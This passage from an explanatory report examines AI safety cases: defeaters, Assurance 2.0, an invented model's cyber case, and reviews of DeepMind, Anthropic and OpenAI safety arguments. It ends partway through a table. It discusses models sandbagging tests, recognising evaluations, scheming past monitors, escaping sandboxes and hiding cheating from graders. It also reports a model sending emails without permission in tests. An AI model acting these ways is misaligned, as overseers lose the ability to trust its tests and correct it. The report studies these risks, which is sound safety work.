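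One difficulty is that defeaters can themselves have defeaters. In a standard example, we see someone who looks just like Tom Grabit steal a library book and conclude that Tom stole it. Unknown to us, Tom's mother says that he is away on a trip and that his identical twin is in the library. Her statement would defeat our belief, but she has dementia, Tom has no twin, and he did steal the book. So the criterion has to be that a belief has no *undefeated* defeaters. Checking this could go on for ever, since whatever defeats the mother's statement might have a defeater too.

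Rushby departs from the philosophers because he wants to know whether engineers have good enough grounds. For that purpose, they can follow a chain of objections until nobody has a further specific doubt. If a customer reports that M broke into a network, and the records show that the customer typed the crucial commands, the developer keeps both facts on file. It need not investigate further until someone has a reason to question the records.

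Another worry is that staff may spend months on objections that come to nothing. Rushby believes that in a truly indefeasible case they can dismiss such objections quickly, since they will already have recorded the reasons. That is convincing for objections raised late, but staff still have to work out those reasons in the first place.

A developer who tries to anticipate everything may also pad the case with "just in case" material, and reviewers may raise one fanciful objection after another. Rushby leaves it to good engineering management to check whether each addition is relevant and necessary. He thinks the criterion helps with fanciful objections, because a developer with a full record can show that an objection has come up before or has an answer.

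The most serious objection is that nobody can know they have thought of everything. Rushby treats this doubt, like any other, as doubt about the evidence. M's safety case says that every damaging attack needs a skill on a list. Rushby would have the developer claim that the list is complete (Claim 3), not that it is *probably* complete, and support the claim with evidence about how the specialists drew up the list, how carefully they worked and how well their method has done before. Reviewers then know exactly which claim and evidence to challenge.

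A similar problem arises in physics. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in its temperature, unless something rigid encases it or someone is hammering one end, and the list of possible exceptions has no end. The philosopher Carl Hempel thought such open-ended exceptions raised a problem for scientific laws. Rushby admits that, in the abstract, nobody can be sure of having listed all the assumptions an argument needs. But he prefers a developer who states its assumptions and says "this is where we make our stand" to one who says there may be others.

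The reply makes the doubt easier to find without reducing it. M's specialists may have followed the best available method and still missed a kind of attack that nobody in their field had imagined. Rushby himself says that assurance depends on being able to list the possibilities. He thinks engineers can do this for a conventional aircraft, but that machine learning makes it harder because the software's inner workings are opaque. Bloomfield and Rushby add that it may be infeasible to find reasons to trust an AI system after it is built, because it lacks the kind of design that could supply those reasons. So M's developer can use indefeasibility to guide what it looks for, but would have trouble showing that M's case meets that standard.

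### Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 turns the criterion into a procedure. Developers search their safety case for reasons to believe the claim, then for reasons to doubt it, and finally decide which remaining doubts they can accept.

The positive view covers the argument and the evidence. Developers may use only five kinds of step: making a vague claim precise, splitting a claim into parts, replacing a claim about one thing with a claim about another, calculating, and bringing in evidence. Each step needs a written justification, and many also need a side-claim stating the condition under which the step holds. Developers must also separate what they measured from what they want to conclude. For example, "M failed 300 attempts" is a measurement, and the developer has to justify moving from it to the useful conclusion, "M has none of the skills." Software can check that the pieces fit together,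 but people have to judge whether each justification is sound.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) describe the negative view in detail in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*. The process starts with a doubt, which may be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". Someone attaches the doubt to a particular part of the argument, refines it into a defeater and builds a small case for or against that defeater. Until they settle the matter, the affected claim and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported. One open doubt at the bottom of M's tree would therefore leave Claim 1, that M's cyber risk is acceptably low, without support.

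If the defeater is correct, the developer has to change the argument or the system, or accept the flaw if it is small enough. If the defeater is mistaken, the developer keeps the record so that later reviewers with the same worry can find the answer. A correct defeater doesn't usually make the top claim false. For example, if M turned out to have one skill on the list, the argument for Claim 2 would fail, but M might still be unable to carry out a whole attack without expert help.

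Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an electrician who has installed a new light. The electrician argues that the light is fine because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are fine, and nothing else matters. A reviewer objects that a light that works now may soon fail. The electrician can partly answer this by showing that the bulb is a long-lasting LED. But nobody has shown that the switch and the wiring will last, so the claim that the light is fine stays unsupported until the electrician extends the argument to cover the future. M's developer has left a similar gap, since customers may later have better prompts and tools.

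The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters, which contradict a claim, from undercutting defeaters, which give grounds to doubt that the claim follows from the reasons offered for it. Engineers later added undermining defeaters, which give grounds to doubt the evidence. If a customer has already used M to wreck a firm's network without expert help, that rebuts Claim 2. If M recognised that it was being tested, that undercuts the inference from its failures to its inability, even though the log is accurate. If the marking script was broken, that undermines the log.

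Each kind calls for a different response. Developers can deal with a broken script by repairing it and rerunning the tests. If M recognised the tests, rerunning them is useless, because an accurate log would still not support the conclusion. After a real attack, the developer has to withdraw the claim, whatever the tests showed.

Some doubts remain, and Assurance 2.0 allows developers to accept the small ones as residual doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby measure a doubt's size by its risk, which is the likelihood of the problem multiplied by the harm it would cause. A *significant* doubt is above the threshold for concern on its own, so the developer must remove or reduce it. *Minor* doubts are each below the threshold but could exceed it together, so a developer might be able to accept ten of them but not a hundred. *Negligible* doubts stay below the threshold even in large numbers. Bloomfield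 and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, also call a group of minor doubts *manageable* if the developer can keep its total risk below the threshold.

So an indefeasible case may contain doubts, as long as people have examined them and consciously judged that they don't change the decision. The weak point is the threshold, which Bloomfield and Rushby leave to expert judgement for now. For an AI model, the experts may have little evidence for judging either the likelihood or the harm. Assessors finish by writing a sentencing statement explaining how they understand the system, what they make of the case and whether they would allow the system to be used. This at least gives others a judgement from named people to dispute.

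### Eliminative argumentation

Developers can also build a case through eliminative argumentation, in which they list the reasons why the system might be unsafe and refute them. If they refute every possible reason, the system is safe. The approach goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that people could establish a scientific theory by ruling out the ways it could be false. Charles Weinstock, John Goodenough and Ari Klein adapted the approach for safety engineering. Assurance 2.0 supports it, though Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer positive arguments.

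Confidence grows as the developers refute reasons for doubt, or defeaters. How much it grows depends on how plausible each defeater was, so the number refuted is a poor measure. M's developer could refute fifty far-fetched defeaters and leave the likely one unanswered. The method also depends on how complete the list is, and a developer who thinks of fewer defeaters will finish sooner and feel just as confident.

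An eliminative argument has the advantage of directing attention to what could go wrong. Someone making one about M would start from the statement that M *can* carry out a damaging attack without expert help, and ask how that could be true even though M failed 300 times. Most of the answers would also be defeaters of the original case.

### Six defeaters for Model M

Suppose the developer's staff and an outside assessor raise six defeaters against M's safety case and investigate them all. M and the findings in the last column are invented.

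| Defeater | What it attacks | What would settle it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The marking script missed some successes | The evidence (the log) | Running the script on correct solutions, and having a person reread the logs | Resolved. The script recognises all 50 correct solutions, and the logs contain no missed success |
| A recent attack used a skill that is not on the list | Claim 3, that the list is complete | Adding the skill and testing M on it | Resolved by changing the case. M fails the new tasks |
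| M succeeds too rarely for 300 attempts to show it | The inference from no successes to no skill | Many more attempts, on new tasks | Residual. After 3,000 independent failures, the limit on M's success rate is about 0.1 percent |
| Customers will find better prompts and tools than the testers did | The inference from the testers' results to what customers can do | A month-long trial by outside specialists | Residual. The specialists get no attack out of M, and the developer schedules another trial in six months |
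| M recognised the tests and held back | The inference from failure to inability | Checks that work on a model that is holding back | Fatal to Claim 2 as worded. The checks find nothing, but would miss half of such models |
| M helps experts do more damage | The inference from Claim 2 to Claim 1 | A trial of experts working with and without M | Fatal to Claim 1 as worded. The experts work twice as fast with M |

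The fifth defeater is hard to justify as a residual doubt, even though nobody found any sign that M was holding back. On the earlier figures, passing such a check still leaves about a 3 percent chance that M has the ability. If it does, any customer with an account might be able to wreck a firm's network, and few people would call that risk minor. Bloomfield and Rushby also rule out treating a suspicion that a reasoning step is *wrong* as a residual doubt, however good the rest of the case is.

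A defeater that is fatal to the claim need not end the product. The developer could add a filter that blocks hacking requests, watch for customers who try to get round it, and claim instead that either M lacks the skills or the safeguards will stop people from using them. M's holding back would then cause harm only if the safeguards also failed. The developer would have to defend the safeguards against other defeaters, such as the possibility that a thief steals the model's weights and runs it without the filter.

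The developer could answer the sixth defeater more easily by narrowing Claim 1 to customers with no security training, because the trial of experts would then no longer contradict it. But this would not make the firms that skilled attackers target any safer. Narrowing a claim is honest when the developer also restricts who can use the system, or makes a separate case for the risk the narrower claim leaves out.

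Even at a rate of 0.1 percent, M would succeed about ten times in 10,000 malicious attempts. The assessor could accept this because a customer who completes one practice exercise is still far from being able to carry out a damaging attack. An assessor who thought the exercises were closer to real attacks would not accept it.

### Writing to persuade

The developer chose which defeaters to investigate and wrote up the findings. Rushby, citing a 2011 paper by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, says the main objection to assurance cases is that they invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that supports what one already believes. The official definition of a safety case asks for a "compelling" argument, and someone trying to write a compelling argument that M is safe may pay less attention to signs that it isn't.

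Rushby's remedy is to have several reviewers with different points of view attack the case, and to keep a record of their challenges and the replies. This should reduce the problem, but the problem can recur in the record itself. The staff who know the case best want to release the product, and they can fill the record with weak objections that they already know how to answer. An assessor should therefore check who raised each defeater and whether any of them led to a change. If M's record contained forty defeaters, all raised by the developer's own staff and all refuted, the assessor would have reason to be suspicious.

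Even when a case is honest, the person who approves the release may not understand it, and so may not be persuaded for good reasons. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, think this is a growing danger. In the past, writing a good safety case showed that its writers understood the system. Now developers work under time pressure and can have AI systems write documents that look coherent but that no human has thought through.

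Barrett and colleagues want developers to show that the safety case contains enough understanding. The decision-maker should then show that they have grasped it. This draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who pointed out that people often understand things through "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are not literally true but are true enough for the purpose. Safety cases routinely rely on them. One is the assumption that M has the same chance of success on every attempt, which stops being true enough if the 300 attempts cover only 30 tasks. Barrett and colleagues ask developers to identify such simplifications and explain why each is good enough for the decision.

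They also warn about cases that are coherent because their authors left out awkward facts. They want reviewers to ask, among other things, whether a case's authors played down dissenting experts' views, or made the argument work only by drawing a narrower boundary around the system. M's developer would have to answer the second question if it dealt with the expert attackers by narrowing Claim 1.

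The decision-maker then writes a *Personal Understanding Statement*, a small assurance case for the claim that they understand enough to make this decision. It covers the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision and its consequences, and why this is the right decision to be making. The decision-maker should be able to reason about each of these, explain it, predict the effects of a change, challenge it and say how it might need revising. For example, M's managing director could be asked what would happen to Claim 2 if the marking script proved faulty, and would have to answer without help from an AI system.

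Nobody can master every detail, so the statement allows "warranted deference". The managing director may rely on the head of security about M's internal workings, but has to say why that trust is reasonable. The statement also lists what the decision-maker does not understand and notes whether the decision depends on each item. The managing director can ignore how a test's software works if only its result matters. But if the decision depends on whether M held back and the director cannot follow the evidence about that, the gap counts as a defeater. Any remaining unease is a reason to search further, and it becomes a defeater if the search doesn't remove it.

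### A trial at an invented company

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work alongside people in places such as car factories. Its chief executive wants programmers to use an AI coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. The company requires a very low risk of injury and less than $10 million in losses from faulty code, and worries that the agent might make mistakes or secretly work against it. Four people with backgrounds including safety engineering and philosophy played the experts and decision-makers, supported by the project's leader and the method's inventor. The work took twelve weeks.

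The team began with a published Google DeepMind case that its models could not scheme, hoping to reuse it as a component, but found defeaters that RobotCorp could not resolve. So they limited the agent to the product development team, widened the system under study to include how the company checks its code, and added controls. They also changed the chief executive's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in developing the controls and gathering evidence for a later deployment decision.

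Barrett and colleagues conclude that the method "drove the engineering". The trial supports this, since the objections led to changes in the system and stopped the team from claiming more than they could defend. However, when the team couldn't make the argument that one decision required, they switched to a decision that needed a weaker argument. This was sensible for people with no product to launch, but a company with a launch date might pick whichever decision its evidence already supports.

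Comparing the case with official British guidance on insider threats exposed further gaps. The team had not considered that the AI might influence employees for the worse, teach a malicious employee new skills or give another attacker access to company systems. Barrett and colleagues say these possibilities needed more investigation than there was time for, so the trial ended with known defeaters unresolved.

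Much of the method also went untested. The team designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding, but nobody took them, so the trial doesn't show whether the tests can distinguish real understanding from the appearance of it. There was little evidence to weigh because the controls existed only on paper, and the team did not analyze residual risk. Writing the understanding statements did lead team members to admit gaps in their knowledge of a case they had helped write. Barrett and colleagues leave open how far deference can extend. A chief executive may rely on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers, and it is unclear what would justify trust at each step.

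They also sketched how the method would apply to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superhuman AI. The same structure seemed to fit, but the argument had to concern AI systems in general and rely mostly on theory and indirect evidence.

### Keeping the case up to date

Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases mostly concern the moment of release. They warn of "paper safety", where a case becomes a bureaucratic document that confirms a decision already made. In their approach, developers first identify hazards, then assess and control the risk from each, and monitor it until they retire the system. The safety case records and explains that work.

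For M, the developer would begin with a possible harm, such as a customer shutting down a hospital's network, and ask how it could happen. M might do the damage alone, help a skilled attacker or be stolen. By starting there, the team would have noticed the expert attackers at once, instead of starting from 300 failures and needing an outsider to point them out. The developer could also have acted much earlier, for instance by removing attack code from the training data. Feakins and colleagues give similar examples, such as training a model differently so that it knows less about biological and chemical weapons. They also suggest that managers consider, before building a new type of model, whether its reasoning will be hard to monitor.

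Feakins and colleagues use the same point to answer Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They reply that building a proper case involves gathering evidence about risk throughout development. This answers the complaint that cases are mere paperwork, but not Leveson's complaint about bias, because a developer can be biased the whole time.

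A safety case that covers a system's whole life also has to change as evidence arrives, and engineers call this a dynamic safety case. For this reason, Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal to turn safety case arguments into fixed standards. Assurance 2.0 offers a simple way to keep M's case current, although its inventors mainly describe it for use in development and review. The developer can list in advance the events that reopen the case, such as a new version of M, a published attack that uses an unlisted skill, a customer's report of a break-in, or the end of the six months before the next outside trial. Each event would add a new doubt to the relevant claim, and Claim 1 would be unsupported until somebody resolved that doubt.

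The developer would still have to decide what happens to customers while staff investigate. If M stays on sale during that time, the label "unsupported" has no effect on them. Updating can also be one-sided, because a year without known incidents is easy to add to a case, while a worrying rumour usually has to be investigated first. Listing the events before release makes it harder for the developer to ignore the inconvenient ones.

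### Does any of this catch errors?

There is little direct evidence that these methods work. Bloomfield and colleagues cite reports that engineers have successfully used eliminative argumentation on real systems, including the one that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage. But they give no figures for how many flaws it found or how many of those an ordinary review would have missed. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* acknowledges that using defeaters explicitly is new and that the best ways to raise and manage them need further evaluation. Rushby hopes that his approach would reliably reject cases as bad as the one for the Boeing 737 Max's flight software, but he offers no trial in which reviewers used it on such cases without knowing the outcome.

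The RobotCorp trial provides some evidence that the method exposes gaps, but it had no comparison group. Four people who spent twelve weeks reading a case with any method would probably have found some problems. The same people also judged whether the problems mattered, and because the company was fictional, nobody could find out later whether they had missed something worse.

Language models might help by proposing defeaters, since a model can produce hundreds of objections in minutes and has no career that depends on the release. In their 2024 reports, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that they were exploring ways to automate part of the work, but that people still proposed the defeaters. The panel of GPT-4o mini copies described earlier only rated objections that people had given it, so its ratings don't show whether it would have noticed an objection that people had missed.

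An automated critic could also flood the staff with the fanciful objections that Rushby worried about, and copies of one model might all overlook the same flaw. A fair test would plant known errors in a set of safety cases, give the cases to reviewers with and without a language model, and count how many errors each group found and how many false alarms it had to work through.

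## How have AI developers' safety arguments fared under outside review?

Outside reviewers have found many faults in developers' safety arguments but have rarely concluded that a developer's verdict was wrong. They have had little material to review. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published detailed arguments that outsiders have examined, and OpenAI has published guidelines on what such arguments should contain.

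### DeepMind's case that Gemini could not scheme

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. Their paper, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, applies it to the use of Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. It is hard to prove that a model has good goals, so they argued that this one could not do severe harm even if its goals were bad. That makes it an inability argument, like the one for Model M:

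```
CLAIM    The model, in this deployment, could not cause
         severe harm even if its goals were bad.
 ├─ CLAIM A  Severe harm would take both top human-level
 │           stealth and basic situational awareness.
 │   └─ EVIDENCE  Expert opinion, threat modelling, examples
 └─ CLAIM B  The model lacks at least one of the two.
     └─ EVIDENCE  Results on stand-in tasks
```

Stealth is the ability to evade human oversight without anyone noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is, where it is running and who is watching. If a model needs both abilities to cause severe harm and lacks one, it cannot cause that harm. The argument also has some protection against error, because its conclusion still holds if the assessment of stealth is wrong but the model does lack situational awareness.

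*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people, including Robin Bloomfield. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. They used Assurance 2.0 and followed Nancy Leveson's advice to reviewers by trying to show that the system was *not* safe to deploy, to counter the bias of people defending their own work. DeepMind clarified the meaning of its top claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft.

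The reviewers praised DeepMind for explaining its reasoning more openly than other developers and for releasing the tests so others could run them. DeepMind had also allowed a margin for progress. If a model stays below the company's alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that the models it develops before the next round of testing will not reach the dangerous level either. According to its model card, an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed below that threshold, and Phuong and colleagues extended their case to the model's immediate successors for four months.

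### Does severe harm require stealth?

Claim A was the weakest part of the argument. DeepMind based the requirement for stealth on the premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. If so, an AI model under similar oversight would have to be as good at evading it as the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. DeepMind described its evidence for the premise as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no worked threat model or case studies, only a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over a company.

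The evidence on situational awareness was not much better. DeepMind cited two sources as expert consensus that severe harm requires it. The reviewers thought these sources showed only that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, not that a "basic" level is the minimum for doing severe harm.

The reviewers then looked for counterexamples to the premise about humans. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after installing faulty code that sent over four million orders to the stock market within 45 minutes. Both incidents happened without any stealth, because people had access to a powerful system and the usual checks failed.

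The reviewers had set the threshold for severe harm at a billion dollars. Knight Capital lost less than half that, so only the CrowdStrike example meets their definition. Both incidents were also accidents, whereas DeepMind's paragraph was about people who set out to do damage. An accident doesn't show that a saboteur would succeed, but it does show that a single bad change can get past ordinary checks. A saboteur who disguises a harmful change as an honest mistake also needs far less skill than one who has to hide for months.

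Better testing cannot fix a problem with Claim A. Suppose an assessor is 95 percent sure that Gemini lacks at least one of the two abilities but only 70 percent sure that severe harm requires both. If these judgements are independent, the argument is sound with a probability of

$$0.95 \times 0.70 \approx 0.67$$

Perfect tests would raise this only to 0.70. DeepMind put its effort into the tests, but most of the doubt is about the premise it supported with a single paragraph.

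The reviewers noticed another confusion at their first reading but had no time to pursue it. DeepMind called this an inability argument, but it also depends on safeguards working, because how much stealth a model needs depends on how good the oversight is, and a model that nobody is watching needs none. DeepMind did not describe the safeguards in enough detail for anyone to assess them.

### The model and the system around it

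DeepMind's tests covered only the language model. Staff who use a model inside a company usually connect it to other software, and the reviewers described such a system as having eleven components. The other ten include the software that assembles the model's instructions, a memory that lasts between sessions, the tools the model can operate, the monitors and logs, and the people who approve its work.

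This matters because the other components can supply what the model lacks. A model that cannot work out where it is running may learn this from its instructions or from notes it saved the week before. A series of ordinary actions, none of which a monitor would flag, might add up to something harmful. The reviewers concluded that the deployed system could be dangerous even if the model alone was less capable than the level DeepMind was testing for.

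DeepMind also left the setting vague. "Internal deployment" might mean use by DeepMind's own researchers or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Gmail. A claim that is reasonable for a few research teams could be reckless for teams that send updates to billions of devices. DeepMind's paper did not define "severe harm" either. The company had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms count as severe. The reviewers replied that until society does, the developer has to say what its claim covers.

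The reviewers also pointed out that DeepMind's argument leaves out some ways a model could contribute to severe harm. A misaligned model that helps write the company's monitoring and testing software could make that software slightly less reliable, and a more capable successor might then pass tests it should have failed. The reviewers rated this possibility as low to moderate but rising. Even a model without bad goals could contribute to harm, because as staff hand more of their work to a reliable assistant, they understand less of it and eventually can't tell when something has gone wrong. The reviewers considered this highly plausible without strong oversight.

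Whether the second route counts against DeepMind depends on how one reads the claim. The paper's text is mostly about severe harm "via scheming", and a model is not scheming just because nobody supervises it properly. But the claim at the top of DeepMind's diagram is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, which is much broader. The reviewers took DeepMind to mean the broad version, on the grounds that oversight would prevent severe harm of any kind. On that reading, the short paragraph about human employees has to support even more.

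### How much the tests showed

The reviewers graded the test evidence in words, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They reasoned in terms of likelihood ratios but chose not to assign numbers, because the estimates would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped too much to count as independent.

| Ability | Narrow claim: the model does not reliably show it on these tasks | Broad claim: the model lacks it in actual use |
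|---|---|---|
| Top human-level stealth | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
| Basic situational awareness | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |

The safety case needs the broad claims, as M's does.

The reviewers also objected that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. A model needs situational awareness to recognise a test and stealth to fail it without arousing suspicion, so the models most able to defeat DeepMind's tests are the dangerous ones the tests are supposed to identify. DeepMind could reply that models acquire these abilities gradually, so tests on a series of models should catch one that has only partly developed them and hides its abilities badly. That defence is reasonable as long as the developer tests often enough and no new model improves too much at once.

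DeepMind's commercial interests make the timing harder. Customers want an assistant that understands its situation, plans several steps ahead and can work out what other people believe, and all three abilities would also help a model to scheme. The reviewers point out that DeepMind's safety case relies on its models lacking abilities that the company is actively working to give them. They wanted DeepMind to state what behaviour would invalidate the case, so that the case would not rest on the four-month limit alone.

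Phuong and colleagues had listed several defeaters themselves but expected the case to hold in the near future anyway. They did not estimate how large those risks were or explain why they were acceptable, so the reviewers treated them as open defeaters rather than residual doubts. The reviewers did not estimate confidence in the whole case because they saw no point in doing so before its logic had passed review.

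### Was the review fair?

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on the deployment of Gemini 2.5 Pro or had published it only as research, but they judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. Some of their criticisms are much weaker if the paper was only research, such as the complaint that it lacked a hazard log, risk-reduction targets and other standard engineering documents. DeepMind may also have such documents and not have published them. The case's departure from the reviewers' preferred format is weak evidence about Gemini's safety.

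The objections to Claim A would hold in either case, and the model DeepMind tested would still differ from the system its staff use. A research paper meant to show how to write a safety case should get its main premise right. The reviewers describe the shortcomings as typical of the whole field.

Finding the flaws took less work than documenting them. When the reviewers first read the paper separately, they collectively noticed most of the concerns they eventually raised. Those with more experience of AI and safety engineering spotted more. The team says that with closer contact, it might have rejected the case early on and asked DeepMind for the missing analysis before spending months on the rest. This suggests that a few experienced readers could give a developer in a hurry useful criticism within days.

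The published review records no changes by DeepMind to its safety case. The review appeared in April 2026, almost a year after the case, when the four months had long expired. The RobotCorp team did use the review, though. Barrett and colleagues report that the team withdrew the part about oversight that it had inherited from DeepMind's case. They add that companies like RobotCorp would benefit if developers supplied each model with a safety case that customers could build into their own, which developers do not currently do.

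### Anthropic's sabotage reports

Anthropic made a more modest claim in its 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It argued that the risk of "autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes" was very low but not negligible, and did not claim that the models were incapable of sabotage. It also said that the assessment would apply to future models within a stated range. A team inside Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, reviewed the report.

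For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without the passages it planned to keep secret, along with other material. That is far more than DeepMind's reviewers had. By comparing the two versions, an assessor can tell readers whether the company removed anything that would change their minds.

METR broadly agreed with Anthropic about the size of the risk. But it had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were given in good faith, and its reviewers warned that their methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the process. They thought verification would become more important as models became more capable of subverting tests. Access to an unredacted report doesn't solve this problem, because the developer writes that version too. If M's staff had left forty crashed attempts out of their log, the unredacted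 report would also omit them.

The wording of the claim also makes agreement easier. "Very low" might mean one in a thousand to Anthropic and one in a hundred thousand to a reviewer, and both could accept the claim. A numerical limit like the one Buhl and colleagues suggest would prevent this, but Anthropic would have had great difficulty showing that it met such a limit. A vague claim that the evidence can support is better than a precise one that it can't, but outsiders cannot easily tell when a vague claim has turned out to be false.

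Anthropic published another report in February 2026, on Claude Opus 4.6. It described tests in which the model gave help towards making chemical weapons and sent emails without permission, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. These incidents make it harder to argue that the model has no tendency to exceed its instructions, so the argument for low risk has to depend more on the model's limited abilities, or on people noticing what it does. They don't contradict a claim of low sabotage risk, since sending an unauthorised email is far less serious than contributing to a catastrophe.

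METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places. METR again agreed that the risk was low. Its main worries were that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's alignment tests and that some misaligned behaviour might have gone undetected. METR was therefore questioning the link between behaviour in tests and behaviour in use, which is also the fifth assumption behind M's 300 failures.

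This review did lead to changes. METR (2026) reviewed the February 11 version of the report and a revision that Anthropic sent it on March 3, and explained the differences. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision, and promised a new review if other changes affected its opinion. But Opus 4.6 was already on sale by then, so METR could help improve the report but could not influence the decision to release the model.

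### Research that speeds up before it is automated

METR was more critical of one section of a wider risk report that Anthropic issued the same month. The section covered the risk from automated research and development, in which AI systems might take over the work of building better ones. Progress could then become too fast for safety work or governments to keep up.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) questioned evidence that Anthropic had taken from a survey, because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind. People may sincerely misjudge how much an AI system speeds up their work. The survey measured people's beliefs about the model, so it gave only indirect evidence of the capabilities Anthropic needed to assess.

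The other criticism was of the argument itself, which METR thought overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work. Better survey data would not have fixed this. M's developer made the same mistake when it overlooked the expert attackers. Both developers asked whether the system could do the whole job alone, but part of the danger came from people and systems working together.

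METR wrote two versions of this review, one of the report as it stood on April 27, 2026, and one that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. The report and the review apply only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had.

Anthropic has since raised its own estimate of alignment risk, from "very low" for Claude Opus 5 to "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. A rating can worsen because a model behaves worse, could do more damage if it misbehaved, or has become harder to test. The rating alone doesn't show which of these has happened, and they call for different remedies. More realistic tests might solve the testing problem, for example, but wouldn't reduce the damage a model could do.

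### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that safety cases should begin during training. It thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally, these documents would amount to safety cases, a goal OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody has studied.

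A model can do damage during training if it can act on real computers, as OpenAI learned from the attack on Hugging Face in July. The Indian Express describes guidelines for training models to behave as intended, containing them and monitoring them. Under these guidelines, developers should clean up training tasks so that models don't earn rewards for cheating. They should let earlier versions of the model attack the sandbox (the closed environment it works in) to find weaknesses, after analysing whether this is safe. They should also keep records that nobody can alter, and have a monitoring system that can pause a run and alert staff.

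Some of the guidelines protect the evidence about a model's safety as well as the public. OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds that block further progress. It also says the automated graders that assign rewards shouldn't see a model's chain of thought. Otherwise, a model might learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while it continues to cheat, and the developer would lose one of its best ways of detecting the cheating.

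A developer that did all this would still need to argue that the precautions were enough for this particular model. Suppose M's developer wants to train M for another month and argues that M cannot escape its sandbox because last week's version tried and failed. This assumes that M will not become much better at escaping during the month, even though the training is meant to make it more capable. The developer would have to keep repeating the test during training or show that the sandbox would hold a much stronger model.

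The guidelines cover only training. In November 2026, OpenAI described the rest of the process in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, in which a model has to pass a safety review to move from research to internal use, and again before its public release. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the policy, adds that OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and that it expects this to slow down releases. Each stage relies on a different main protection, and so on a different assumption:

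| Stage | Main protection | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training | Sandboxes with limited permissions and no live internet access | The model cannot find a way out |
| Internal use | Tests of alignment, and close monitoring of what the model does | Test behaviour carries over to real work, and monitors notice trouble in time |
| Public release | Safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour on a large scale | Users do not find ways round them faster than staff can respond |

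The middle stage may be the hardest to defend because staff can connect the model to the internet, internal messages and the company's code. Containment therefore offers less protection, and OpenAI has to rely more on the model's good behaviour. DeepMind's safety case covered the same setting, and its reviewers found the oversight there poorly described.

OpenAI says it can stop its research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, a figure more useful to an assessor than any general assurance. But in the cyber template that Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined, the switch-off took only one day of a seven-day response. A faster switch would have shortened that response very little, and a model can do a lot before anyone gives the order.

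RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a news report in Ukrainian, also describes how OpenAI weighs different kinds of evidence about alignment: fixed tests, observation of real use, and audits in which AI agents deliberately search for bad behaviour. Fixed tests help compare successive models, but they cover only known problems, and models may learn to recognise them. Audits can reveal unexpected problems, but their findings depend on the auditor's methods and access, and don't show how often the problems occur in practice. OpenAI considers the combination more convincing than any one method, although fixed tests and audits are both weaker evidence if the model can recognise them.

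According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring in the summer of 2026 and found weaknesses. OpenAI says it has since fixed them, but the article reports that the nonprofits had not verified the fixes. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations to carry out assessments from inside the company.

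### What the reviews changed

That makes four published arguments with a substantial outside review:

| Argument | Reviewer | Main objection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
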